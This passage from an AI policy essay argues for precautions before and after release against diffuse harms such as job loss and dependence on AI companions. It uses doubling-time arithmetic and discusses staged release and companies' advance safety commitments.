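The last row roughly matches the employment gap for young Americans, which grew from 15% to 19% in 11 months. If it kept growing at that rate, it would double in about 32 months, so waiting for good evidence before acting would do harm, but not disastrous harm. Networks of fake accounts run by AI could grow much faster, because an operator can copy software in minutes. Growth always slows eventually because a harm can only reach so many people, but it may not slow soon enough to help.

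The same calculation shows how early a trigger has to be. If society will accept a harm reaching at most 100,000 people, and the harm doubles every six months, the two-year delay has to begin when the harm affects only 6,250. With a one-month response, the delay can begin at about 22,000. Surveys often miss effects that small, which is the best argument for taking some precautions before release.

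Some harms are also hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption to the labour market could cause instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. Similarly, a benefits office that has dismissed the staff who knew how to process claims can't switch off its AI system without leaving claimants unpaid.

Dependence makes individual users harder to protect too. Do and colleagues found more anxiety in posts after companies restricted or withdrew AI companions, so a regulator that acts late may hurt some of the people it wants to help. A popular product also has millions of users who will object to changes, and its owner has more money to resist them.

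Monitoring after release gives companies a further advantage, because they hold most of the data. A company can define a problem narrowly, change its classifier or publish only the favourable results. OpenAI's own *AI policy window* says time is running out to set lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. Regulators could at least decide before release which records a company must keep and who may see them.

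A monitoring requirement is easier to justify than a ban because it does not depend on a forecast of harm. Measuring wellbeing or hiring before a product launches is also inexpensive, and nobody can collect that baseline afterwards. Stricter precautions make most sense for harms that could grow quickly or would be hard to undo, especially if the precautions are easy to lift.

### Staged release and advance commitments

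Staged release, in which a developer makes a model available to more people step by step, lies between a threshold before release and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI tried it with GPT-2 in 2019, when it feared people would use the model to produce fake news. It published larger and larger versions over nine months, and said before releasing the last one that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

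Suppose a product will eventually have 100 million users, but only a million can use it in the first stage. A problem that seriously harms one user in 10,000 would then harm about 100 people before the developer had a chance to fix it, instead of the 10,000 it would harm if everyone had access at once. If the developer chooses the first million at random, it can also compare them with people still waiting.

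But a small first stage can't reveal harms that depend on nearly everyone using the same model, such as a narrower public debate. It also reveals little about harms that take years to appear, because no company will wait that long while its rivals release their products. A regulator could reduce the pressure to release early by applying the same stages to every company.

Companies can also commit in advance to act on particular evidence. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published safety policies. METR's earlier *Common Elements* (2025) describes commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. These policies mostly concern what a model can do. For example, *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) notes that Anthropic might release models in phases depending on tests of their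 cyber abilities, while persuasion was only a candidate for a future threshold.

A commitment on diffuse harm would have to refer to what happens to users. The maker of an AI companion could promise to run a randomised trial and, if users were measurably lonelier after six months, to change the product's default settings within 30 days. An outside auditor would decide whether the result required the change. The company could still abandon a voluntary promise when it became expensive, as OpenAI abandoned its persuasion levels, so the regulator would need the power to enforce it.
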